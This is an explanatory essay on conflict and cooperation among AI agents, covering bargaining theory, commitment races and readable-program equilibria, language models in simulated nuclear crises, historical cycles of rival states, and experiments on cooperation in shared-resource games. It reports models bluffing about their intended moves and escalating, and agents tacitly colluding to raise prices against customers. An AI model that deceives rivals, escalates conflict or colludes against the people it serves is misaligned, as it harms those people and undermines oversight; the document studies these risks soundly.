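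Coalitions can also protect the weak. If one agent becomes strong enough to threaten the rest, they have a reason to join forces against it, which scholars of international politics call balancing. But each would prefer that the others do the fighting, and the winners still have to divide what they win. An agent may also hold back if victory would leave its ally dominant.

Bargaining also has more chances to fail when there are more agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, though most of those pairs might have nothing to fight over. An agent with many rivals must also consider how they will interpret a concession in any one dispute. They may conclude that fighting would do it serious harm, and make demands of their own. Fearon notes that a state may choose a harmful war to avoid giving that impression.

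In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) asks when anarchy can last. By "anarchy" he means any situation in which no higher authority controls rivals, so they can take and hold resources by force. Each participant divides its effort between using the resources it has and fighting over who holds them. This arrangement can be stable, and his examples include animal territories, gold-rush miners and the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago.

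Anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. A common formula for the returns to fighting sets the ratio of the two sides' winnings equal to the ratio of their fighting efforts raised to a power *m*, which measures how decisive fighting is. A side that fights twice as hard as its rival gets 59 per cent of the resources if *m* is 0.5 and 89 per cent if *m* is 3. When *m* is high, a small lead can grow until one side controls everything. Adding rivals who live off the same resources also leaves less for each, which brings their incomes closer to the survival minimum.

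When anarchy breaks down, it may give way to hierarchy or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, like fish in the open sea. Which is more likely among AI agents depends partly on how decisive their conflicts are (*m*). *m* would be high if one successful cyberattack could capture most of a rival's computers, and lower if agents could easily keep backups and repel intruders.

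### Agents that can read each other

AI agents might avoid some of these failures because they are programs. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that an AI agent could copy itself and let a rival inspect the copy, which could show that the agent isn't bluffing. A government can't let rivals inspect its leaders' minds this way.

Sometimes agents can avoid a fight just by being able to prove their strength. The strongest agents have a reason to reveal it, then the strongest of those still silent, and so on, until rivals take silence as a sign of weakness. This fails if the proof would also expose a secret or a vulnerability. An agent could then agree to disclose everything if its rival commits to not using the knowledge against it, and the two could settle the dispute by a lottery that matches their chances in a war. In the first example, the lottery would be worth 0.6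 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from fighting. Clifton reports that agents that can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an equilibrium that avoids wasteful conflict.

Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two copies of this program therefore get 3 each. A player who switches to a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

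That program is brittle, because one extra comma in the other's code makes it defect. A more flexible program, called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate if they have enough time to search for a proof, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate, and it would be true if it were provable because each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. FairBot still defects against a program that always defects.

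This theory is far from describing current agents, which run on neural networks that nobody can yet read like an ordinary program. Clifton also gives reasons why more advanced agents might still fight. They might gain the power to start a destructive conflict before they learn to inspect one another or build trustworthy successors. Even if they knew how to become more transparent, the work could take so long that a rival pulled ahead. Some agents may also be so complex that others could predict their actions only by running expensive simulations.

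To avoid broken promises, two agents could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But partial progress towards this kind of commitment could make things worse, because an agent that becomes better at keeping its promises also becomes better at making threats, and may make more of them.

Clifton adds that some agents might mind conflict less. Training that rewards an agent for beating its opponents, rather than for doing well, could produce something like spite. If A and B each valued a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to itself, the bargaining range in the first example would shrink from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. A deal would still be possible, but a smaller error would be enough to prevent it.

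### Racing to commit first

Agents that can make firm commitments still have to settle which ones to make. In the game of readable programs, one player could submit a program that defects 60 per cent of the time if the other player always cooperates, and defects every time otherwise. If the other player always cooperates, the first would earn 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 on average, and the other would earn 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The other player does slightly better by accepting this than by defecting, which would earn it 1. Each player would therefore like to be the one making the demand.

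Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about future consequences are especially vulnerable to a dangerous race to make commitments. They give in to threats they believe, and they make threats when they expect the other side to give in. Each therefore wants to commit itself before it learns what the other has committed to. The race resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, because the other must then swerve to survive, but if both do it at once, they crash.

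Kokotajlo imagines two AIs, A and B, that commit early to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. A uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. B uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing a sum of money, and A's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share while B's rises with the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives A 66.7 per cent of the money, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8 per cent. If A has committed to fight unless it gets 66.7 per cent, and B has committed to fight if A demands more than 61.8 per cent, they will fight over less than 5 per cent of the money.

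Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents that foresee this problem may commit before thinking long enough, because they would all benefit from waiting but each gains by committing early, when it knows less. People seldom carry out such threats today, but an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, which no person can do, and might have less to fear from retaliation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is large.

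*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, narrower hope was that the proposal would stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

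### Making failed bargaining less destructive

If some commitments are bound to clash, agents could agree in advance on what happens when they do. Clifton suggests a series of fallbacks, in which agents whose commitments conflict bargain again under a new set of commitments, and again if that round fails too.

A related idea, which Clifton credits to Oesterheld and Conitzer, is the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every side at least as well off as before, however the bargaining would have gone. For example, A's and B's principals could tell their agents to bargain as they otherwise would, but hold a lottery whenever they would have gone to war. With the earlier numbers, the lottery gives A 0.6 instead of 0.5 and B 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the agents reach a deal, nothing changes.

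It is difficult to ensure that the agents bargain exactly as before. If they took the lottery into account, A would refuse anything below 0.6 and B would refuse to give A more than 0.6. If A would otherwise have got 0.68 by bargaining, it would be worse off, and the guarantee would fail. Each side must therefore be able to check how the other's agent will bargain, which requires much of the transparency and commitment that agents may lack early on.

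Surrogate goals are a similar idea for dealing with threats. A designer could make an agent respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to a threat against something its overseer values. A blackmailer could then get the same result by threatening the harmless thing, and nobody would suffer if the blackmailer carried out the threat. This works only if the blackmailer believes the agent will respond this way.

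### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do. Both models then chose their actions at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They didn't have to do what they had announced. Accidents occasionally made a move more severe than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident.

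At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats seldom worked, as opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

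The models also bluffed, and their actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 gained a reputation for restraint, which its opponents exploited. It lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, but in games with a deadline it escalated much further and won six out of eight.

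The rules help explain these results. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The description of one of the two leaders also stressed a high tolerance for risk. The models could make announcements but couldn't sign binding agreements, so we can't tell from these games whether they would have missed a deal that both preferred. There were only 21 games, and developers have since released much more capable models. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios.

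In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for single decisions instead of playing them against each other. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

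The models' answers depended on details of the question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when extra sentences described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. Answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. When Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. This makes it harder to learn a rival's intentions by testing a copy of it. A single run of the copy might not match what the original does next, and estimating the odds would take many runs.

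## What does the history of rival states and societies show?

Rivalry among states has helped to build societies in which millions of strangers cooperate, but the wars it caused killed huge numbers of people, and many of those societies later broke apart. States are the closest historical parallel to powerful agents with no authority above them. But states are few, and the records are poor for most of the past, so scholars can often fit opposite explanations to the same events.

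### Cycles within states

Structural-demographic theory is meant to explain why a state can be stable for a century or more and then fall into civil war. In this theory, ordinary people, the elite and the state put pressure on one another as a society grows. The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed it to explain early modern revolutions. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, and the historian Sergey Nefedov extended it into a theory of repeated cycles.

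*Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) describes how pressure builds in a society after a new regime restores order. The population grows until land and output no longer keep pace, so food prices rise and real wages fall. The rich gain from cheap labour, and more families can hope for high office. The number of offices hardly changes, so a growing number of ambitious people cannot get one. Meanwhile, the state needs more money for its army and administration, but the elite and the public resist higher taxes. A famine or a lost war that the state could once have survived may then set off a rebellion, with frustrated members of the elite leading the discontented poor.

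The breakdown gradually removes its own causes. War and disease reduce the population, leaving more land for each survivor. They also kill or ruin so many of the elite that the rest can share the available positions and have reason to support a strong government again. Turchin and Nefedov also describe a shorter cycle, in which unrest peaks about every 40 to 60 years. People who have lived through a civil war try to avoid another, but their grandchildren don't remember it.

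The theory combines the pressures in a political stress index:

stress = potential for mass unrest × potential for elite conflict × the state's financial distress

Because the terms multiply, doubling all three makes stress eight times as high, while halving any one of them halves the total.

Orlandi and colleagues measured the three terms for Qing China by farmland per person, competition for official degrees and posts, and the government's budget. The population grew fourfold, and output per person began falling around 1700, long before Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars. More than 20 million people died in the Taiping Rebellion of 1851–64. Orlandi and colleagues conclude that neither foreign attacks nor natural disasters could have brought the dynasty down without these internal pressures.

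### How regular are the cycles?

Turchin (2009), in *Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies*, estimates that a full population cycle takes two to three centuries. He bases this partly on a standard predator-prey model, in which populations rise and fall with a period of roughly 2π/*r* years, where *r* is the yearly growth rate. With growth of 2 to 3 per cent, the formula gives about 210 to 310 years. Turchin calls this estimate very crude, and uses the model only because it is the simplest in which delayed feedback produces cycles.

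The historical evidence includes population peaks in western Europe around 1300 and 1600, and at least four in China between 201 BCE and 960 CE. One reconstruction has China's population reaching 50–60 million at each peak and falling below 20 million in between. These figures rest on tax records, so some of the apparent deaths may be people whom a collapsing government could no longer find. Turchin accepts that the exact numbers are disputed but thinks the swings are real. Even so, two to four swings in a region are too few to establish a regular period.

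Chinese writers described a dynastic cycle long before anyone built a model of it. In the traditional account, a dynasty rises, grows corrupt, loses the Mandate of Heaven (its divine right to rule) and falls to a new one. The historian John K. Fairbank thought this idea had blocked understanding of Chinese history. He saw the succession of dynasties as a rather superficial political pattern on top of more basic changes in technology, the economy, society and culture. Structural-demographic theory partly answers this objection by explaining the cycle through wages, offices and taxes instead of moral decline. But Morris Rossabi, another historian of China, objects that the dynastic scheme makes periods without a strong dynasty seem unimportant. Several Chinese states competed in those periods, so they may be the most useful ones for thinking about a multipolar world.

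Supporters and critics also disagree about how well researchers have tested the theory. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev counted detailed studies of at least twenty crises and judged that the data supported the theory well. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) reviewed the wider field that applies mathematical models to history. Of 35 works mainly about this theory, 16 applied it to particular cases and only two set out to test it. A researcher who starts from a known crisis can usually find some pressure that was rising beforehand, so a proper test also has to count the times when pressure rose and no crisis followed.

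One of the two tests went against the theory. In *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, Georgescu (2023) checked its predictions for industrial societies against American data. The theory predicts that a surplus of workers will drive wages down, but labour supply explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in wage changes between 1980 and 2016, compared with 63 per cent for automation. It also predicts that elite incomes will eventually fall as the elite grows, but they kept rising. Georgescu accepts that the theory has support for pre-industrial societies. The mechanism may therefore depend on an economy in which most people farm a limited amount of land.

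The theory also doesn't predict how bad a crisis will be. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) draws on a sample of 168 crises, whose results ranged from minor disruption to complete collapse, and studies four that ended mildly. One was the conflict in early Republican Rome between the ruling patricians and the ordinary citizens, or plebeians. Between 494 and 287 BCE, plebeians repeatedly protested against debt, unequal landholding and military service. The patricians gave way by forgiving debts, redistributing land and creating the office of tribune to represent the plebeians.

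They had good reason to compromise, because Rome was at war in almost every decade of this period and needed plebeians to fight and grow food. Rome also kept the peace at home partly by taking farmland from the neighbours it conquered. After expansion slowed, the same grievances returned, and from 133 BCE members of the elite fought one another on and off for more than a century.

### Selection between societies

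War may also explain how large states arose. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) argue that war favoured institutions that let very large groups cooperate, such as professional civil services and religions open to all peoples. These institutions benefit a whole society but burden the communities within it, which tend to lose them without outside pressure.

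Their simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide, and each farming square starts as an independent society. The community in each square can gain or lose cooperative institutions, but losing them is much more likely. If a community had a 0.1 per cent chance of gaining an institution in each period and a 2 per cent chance of losing it, only 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or about 5 per cent, of communities would have it in the long run.

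War changes this balance. Societies attack their neighbours, and those with more territory and more cooperative institutions are more likely to win. A conquered square may then adopt the victor's institutions. Adoption becomes more likely as military technology, such as chariots and cavalry, spreads from the Eurasian steppe, the grasslands where nomads rode horses. Mountains make conquest harder.

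Turchin and colleagues compared their model's results with maps of large states between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation in how often such states held each square of farmland. A version without the spread of military technology explained only 16 per cent.

That is a good fit for such a simple model, but it doesn't prove that war was the cause. In a separate analysis by the same researchers, distance from the steppe was the strongest predictor of where large states formed. Horses also carried messages, officials and goods. Anything that spread from the steppe and made a large territory easier to govern could have produced a similar pattern.

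*Peter Turchin's new book* describes a later test of 17 hypotheses that again found war to be the most important driver, though Turchin acknowledges that the underlying theory remains controversial. The Inca empire is a difficult case for the theory. The historian Scheidel (2026) points out in *Toward a New Universal History?* that the Incas built a huge and diverse state without horses, and that their llamas do little to explain it. Commenting on Turchin's *Can math explain history*, Peter Richerson, who studies cultural evolution, argued that peacemakers were as creative as warriors because they invented the institutions that let former enemies live together, and Turchin agreed.

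In this model, the winning institutions survive, but the people who lived under the old ones may not. The victors may convert, expel or kill the inhabitants of a conquered square, and the simulation treats these outcomes alike. The gains are not permanent either. Turchin told Air & Space Magazine, in *3,000 Years of Human History, Described in One Set of Mathematical Equations*, that these institutions, which take resources to maintain, collapse without constant competition. On this view, a lasting peace could slowly weaken cooperation, much as unconditional cooperators can replace tit-for-tat players when nobody is defecting.

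### Did large states serve the people in them?

Luke Kemp, who studies global risks, gives a much darker account of large states in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that corrupt elites captured them, used force to take shared resources, and made them so unequal that they eventually collapsed. Kemp thinks people were generally healthier before such states appeared, and that more democratic societies last longer and recover better. Turchin credits institutions with holding millions of people together, but Kemp thinks people often stayed because a small group had made it hard for everyone else to leave.

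Turchin and Kemp could both be partly right, because they judge success differently. Turchin's simulation rewards a society for holding territory, which a state can do by earning people's loyalty or by forcing them to fight and pay taxes. War may favour either method. Kemp's claim about causes is harder to establish. Inequality often rises before a collapse, but it may also rise in rich states that survive, and nobody can reliably measure the personalities of rulers from two thousand years ago.

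Kemp also co-wrote a statistical study of how long states last, *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, it covered 324 pre-modern states over five millennia, using methods normally used to study human ageing. A state's risk of ending rose for about its first 200 years and then levelled off. States may therefore weaken with age, so that an old state falls to a drought or invasion that a younger one would have survived. The timing fits structural-demographic theory, but also a gradual takeover by elites. The risk may also have levelled off because fragile states disappear early and leave only the sturdy ones.

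Turchin and Kemp both rely on Seshat, a databank of past societies, and its gaps can change a result. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos describe a 2019 paper in *Nature* that used Seshat to argue that complex societies came before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. The paper treated most of the missing evidence as proof that the belief was absent. When other researchers used only the observed data, the result reversed, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021.

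### Europe's rivals and China's empire

After the western Roman Empire fell, no state ever again ruled most of Europe's people. China also broke up several times, but new dynasties reunited it. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's lasting division made modern economic growth possible. Rulers competed for money, soldiers and skilled people, and someone whose ideas displeased one ruler could look for another. The king of Portugal turned down Columbus's plan to sail west, but Spain later paid for it. When China's Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, there was no rival Chinese court to continue them.

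Geography may explain part of the difference between China and Europe. *Spread of the cycles* attributes China's early unity to a core of highly productive farmland in the north, whereas natural barriers divide Europe's best land. China was also more exposed to the steppe, and Turchin's account holds that such exposure favours large states.

Division can't fully explain Europe's growth. India had rival states for long periods without starting an industrial revolution. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century. In his view, Britain moved ahead because it had accessible coal and could draw on land and enslaved labour in the Americas. Scheidel could reply that competition drove Europeans to seek colonies, but then much of the harm from Europe's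 success fell on people outside the competition.

Europeans suffered heavily too. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 killed several million people, mainly in the German lands. Europe remained multipolar, but rivalry eliminated most of its states. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

Neither unity nor division kept ordinary people safe. Unity spared China many wars between neighbours, but a failure of the central government could harm almost everyone. The Taiping Rebellion killed more people than any earlier war within Europe. Division spreads the risk of a bad decision and lets more experiments continue, but it also makes fighting likely.

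### The Concert of Europe

European powers sometimes managed their rivalry without a superior authority. In 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to hold regular meetings, and in 1818 they admitted France, which they had defeated. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, had no army or court. Its members expected one another to settle major disputes by consultation and to avoid taking territory without the others' consent. No two of them went to war with each other until the Crimean War, almost four decades after the 1815 agreement.

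For example, when the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, the powers could easily have been drawn in on opposite sides. Instead, they met in London, accepted Belgium's independence and later guaranteed its neutrality. Regular meetings gave each government a chance to learn what the others would tolerate, which eased the problem of private information, a cause of war in the bargaining model.

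The Concert protected the great powers better than anyone else. Austria crushed a constitutional government in Naples in 1821 with Russian and Prussian approval, and France invaded Spain in 1823 to restore an absolute monarch. Russia put down a Polish uprising in 1830–31, and the other powers allowed it. To Neapolitans and Poles, this looked more like collusion, in Hammond and colleagues' sense, than cooperation.

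Historians also disagree about how much the Concert itself achieved. Paul Schroeder argues that European leaders had learned from decades of war and changed the rules by which they dealt with one another. Sceptics think exhaustion and a rough balance of power would have kept the peace anyway. Both explanations fit the situation by the 1850s, when leaders who had not lived through the Napoleonic Wars as adults were taking over and several wanted to change the borders the Concert had protected.

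### Has war declined?

The great powers have not fought one another on the scale of the world wars since 1945. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker treats this as part of a decline in violence that goes back thousands of years. He credits strong states, trade and wider sympathy for strangers, among other causes. In the prehistoric burial sites he reviews, violence accounts for about 15 per cent of deaths on average. He puts the figure for the twentieth century at about 3 per cent, even counting genocides and man-made famines.

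Critics say the burial sites are few and may overrepresent violent places. Measuring deaths as a share of world population also affects the comparison. If two wars kill the same number of people, the later one looks milder because the population is larger. This share is a reasonable measure of one person's risk, but it is weak evidence of whether states have become more peaceful.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began about every two years, but their death tolls varied enormously. Among the larger wars, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is roughly proportional to *x* raised to the power −0.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare, and a few wars account for most of the deaths.

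Because very large wars are rare, a long period without one is weak evidence that they have become less likely. Suppose wars on the scale of the two world wars began at random, on average once every 60 years. The chance of seeing none for 80 years would still be *e* to the power −80/60, or about 26 per cent. Clauset calculated that the pattern since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it clearly stood out from chance. The danger may still have fallen for the reasons Pinker gives, but the record is too short to confirm them.

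In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked separately at how often states start conflicts and how deadly their wars become. He found no general decline in either, apart from a drop in new conflicts after the Cold War. He argues that international orders such as the Concert of Europe can reduce fighting among their members, but that competition between orders makes fighting more likely. AI agents could likewise form blocs that are peaceful internally but fight each other.

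It is also unclear whether larger societies treat their enemies better. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* found no strong link between the two. People in complex societies cooperate with far more strangers than people in small ones do, but they don't necessarily treat wartime enemies any better.

### What does not carry over to AI agents

Human populations take generations to outgrow their land, but AI agents can multiply as fast as their owners can supply computers. If a population of agents doubled every month, Turchin's 2π/*r* formula would give a cycle of about nine months instead of two or three centuries. The formula assumes that growth and decline happen at similar speeds and that no one intervenes, so this isn't a forecast. Owners could also shut down surplus agents or give them other work, while kings could not easily do either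 with surplus nobles. But the people and companies that own the agents might still compete for a fixed number of powerful positions.

If civil wars return partly because the people who remember them die, AI agents that don't age and keep their memories might stay at peace for longer. But they might also hold grudges for longer, and death would not remove a bad ruler. Their institutions could still become more fragile with age, as states seem to have done over their first two centuries even though new people kept replacing the old.

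Copying could also change how institutions spread. In Turchin's model, successful institutions often spread through conquest, but an AI agent could adopt a rival's way of organising work overnight, without a fight. If agents did fight, the winner might replace every defeated agent with a copy of itself. Human conquerors seldom removed local languages, customs and loyalties so completely, and those that survived could later support a revolt or a new state.

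Diplomats in the Concert of Europe had to judge one another's intentions from letters, spies and conversation. AI agents that could inspect each other's code and records might more easily check whether a rival was keeping an agreement. But the Concert's members accepted limits partly because none could be sure of defeating the others, and inspection might show an agent that it could defeat its rivals.

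The most important difference between past elites and AI agents may be that the elites depended on the people they ruled. Rome's patricians compromised with the plebeians because they could not fight wars or harvest crops without them. AI agents that can copy themselves would not need human soldiers or workers, so people would lose a form of bargaining power that helped the weak even in very unequal states.

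## Do today's AI agents cooperate in repeated games and shared-resource problems?

Language-model agents often cooperate, especially when two of them play many rounds and each can see what the other did. They cooperate much less reliably in large groups, and changing their instructions can reverse a result. Some experiments show how copies of one model behave together. Others let the strategies or models that earn the most spread through a population, where a model that cooperates well with its own copies can still be outcompeted.

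### Two early experiments

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five agents share a fishing lake for twelve simulated months in a simulation called GovSim. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month up to that limit. When the lake is full, they can catch 50 tons a month in total, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock. Each agent chose its catch in private, and the group then saw all the catches and talked. A second version replaced the fish with grass for sheep, and a third with clean river water.

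Most of the 15 models used up the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, made it last the full year in 53 per cent of runs, but in only 33 per cent when a greedy newcomer joined after three months. Talking reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Newer agents can sometimes do better. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example in which all five agents took exactly 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it. But a prompt had first made them work out how their roles and the resource were related, so the example doesn't show what newer models do without that help.

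*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) added selection between generations of agents. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a generous agent could gain only through its reputation with others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders, though results varied between runs of the same model.

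Selection may not explain all of this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that a model might make strategies more or less generous each time it rewrites them, regardless of which strategies survive. The paper's experiment therefore includes a neutral condition for comparison, which Vallinder and Hughes's did not.

### What one model does on its own

A group can reach a shared goal without considering whether it is worth the cost. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with five models in 3,950 games. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends up below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*. If everyone pays an equal share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so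 the group should pay only when *p* is above one half.

When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four models also paid when the risk was zero, so the money protected nothing. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent. When the researchers asked separately which choice earned more, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually answered correctly but kept paying the same amount.

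The original instructions did not state a goal, so the models may have treated helping the group as their task. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude's average payment at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, while Grok 4.20 still paid 36.7. Under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted its payments to the level of risk, paying 7.7 units at 10 per cent and 20.1 at 90 per cent.

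Agents can also cooperate in games where self-interest would leave both worse off. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two Gemini Pro agents play a game in which each chooses a quantity and earns that quantity × (15 − the sum of both quantities). At the Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its choice alone, both choose 5 and earn 5 × (15 − 10) = 25. If both choose 3.75 instead, each earns 3.75 × 7.5, or about 28. The agents started at 5, one cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, and by the fifth both had reached 3.75.

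If these agents were sellers and the price were 15 minus the total, their cooperation would have raised the price from 5 to 7.5. This would be collusion against their customers, like the price-matching in Anthropic's tests.

Whether today's AI agents cooperate depends on what they are told. Agents told to maximise only their current-round payoff settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. In a related bidding game, agents cooperated when they were told why low bids helped everyone and advised to match low bids and punish high ones. With more than two agents, cooperation failed when each could see only the total.

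Better reasoning doesn't guarantee more cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models built to reason at length contributed less to a shared fund than conventional models, which almost never free-rode.

### Which strategies survive selection

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a test of whether a model's cooperative strategies can survive against its aggressive ones. The model writes 25 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and a model then turns them into programs. Every program plays every other for 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Twelve agents, four with each attitude, then copy one another in proportion to their success until one attitude takes over. If attitude made no difference, aggressive agents would take over in a third of runs.

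Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran the test on four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and then, in *Not a Monolith* (2026), on four from Chinese laboratories. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over in 500 runs. The disguised version presented the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the version with errors reversed one move in ten.

| Model | Plain game | Disguised game | Plain game with errors |
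|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 5% | 24% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 24% | 20% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 19% | 31% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 12% | 14% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 9% | 13% | 42% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 1% | 14% | 44% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 2% | 18% | 28% |
| **GLM-5.1** | 8% | 21% | 35% |

Aggression usually failed in the plain game because the other strategies retaliated. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 points a round against its cooperative ones, while the cooperative ones earned 3 with each other. Even when eight of the twelve agents started as aggressive, aggression took over in only 12 to 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance. Adding errors to the game raised the share to between 52 and 77 per cent.

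Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies also helped its aggressive ones. Their takeovers rose from 2 to 23 per cent for Claude, though only from 2 to 4 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. A developer who uses this method to get better strategies could end up with a more aggressive population.

The Chinese and Western models both averaged 5 per cent in the plain game, but models within each group differed much more than the two groups did. The comparison between groups is loose, because each Western company's own model turned its strategies into code, while GPT-5.4 Mini did so for all four Chinese laboratories. The differences among the Chinese models are more reliable. When DeepSeek's model recoded a tenth of the strategies, no laboratory's rate of aggressive takeovers in the plain game changed by more than 4 percentage points.

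These runs stop at the first takeover, so they can't show the repeated rise and collapse of cooperation found in evolutionary models. Cooperative and neutral agents earned almost the same when they played each other, and each took over in 49 per cent of Claude's runs. Which of them wins is therefore largely luck, much like the drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation. To test for a later collapse, the runs would have to continue past the first takeover and reintroduce aggressive agents.

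Each population also contained strategies from only one model. Huynh and colleagues note CoopEval's finding that cooperation based on repeated meetings weakens when the players differ. CoopEval also tests contracts, mediators and reputation.

### When agents can read each other's programs

Theory suggests that agents could cooperate more safely if each could read the other's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand such programs. The models had to predict which of 239 prisoner's dilemma strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when almost every name in the code was scrambled. An agent that misjudges one program in six could still make damaging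 mistakes.

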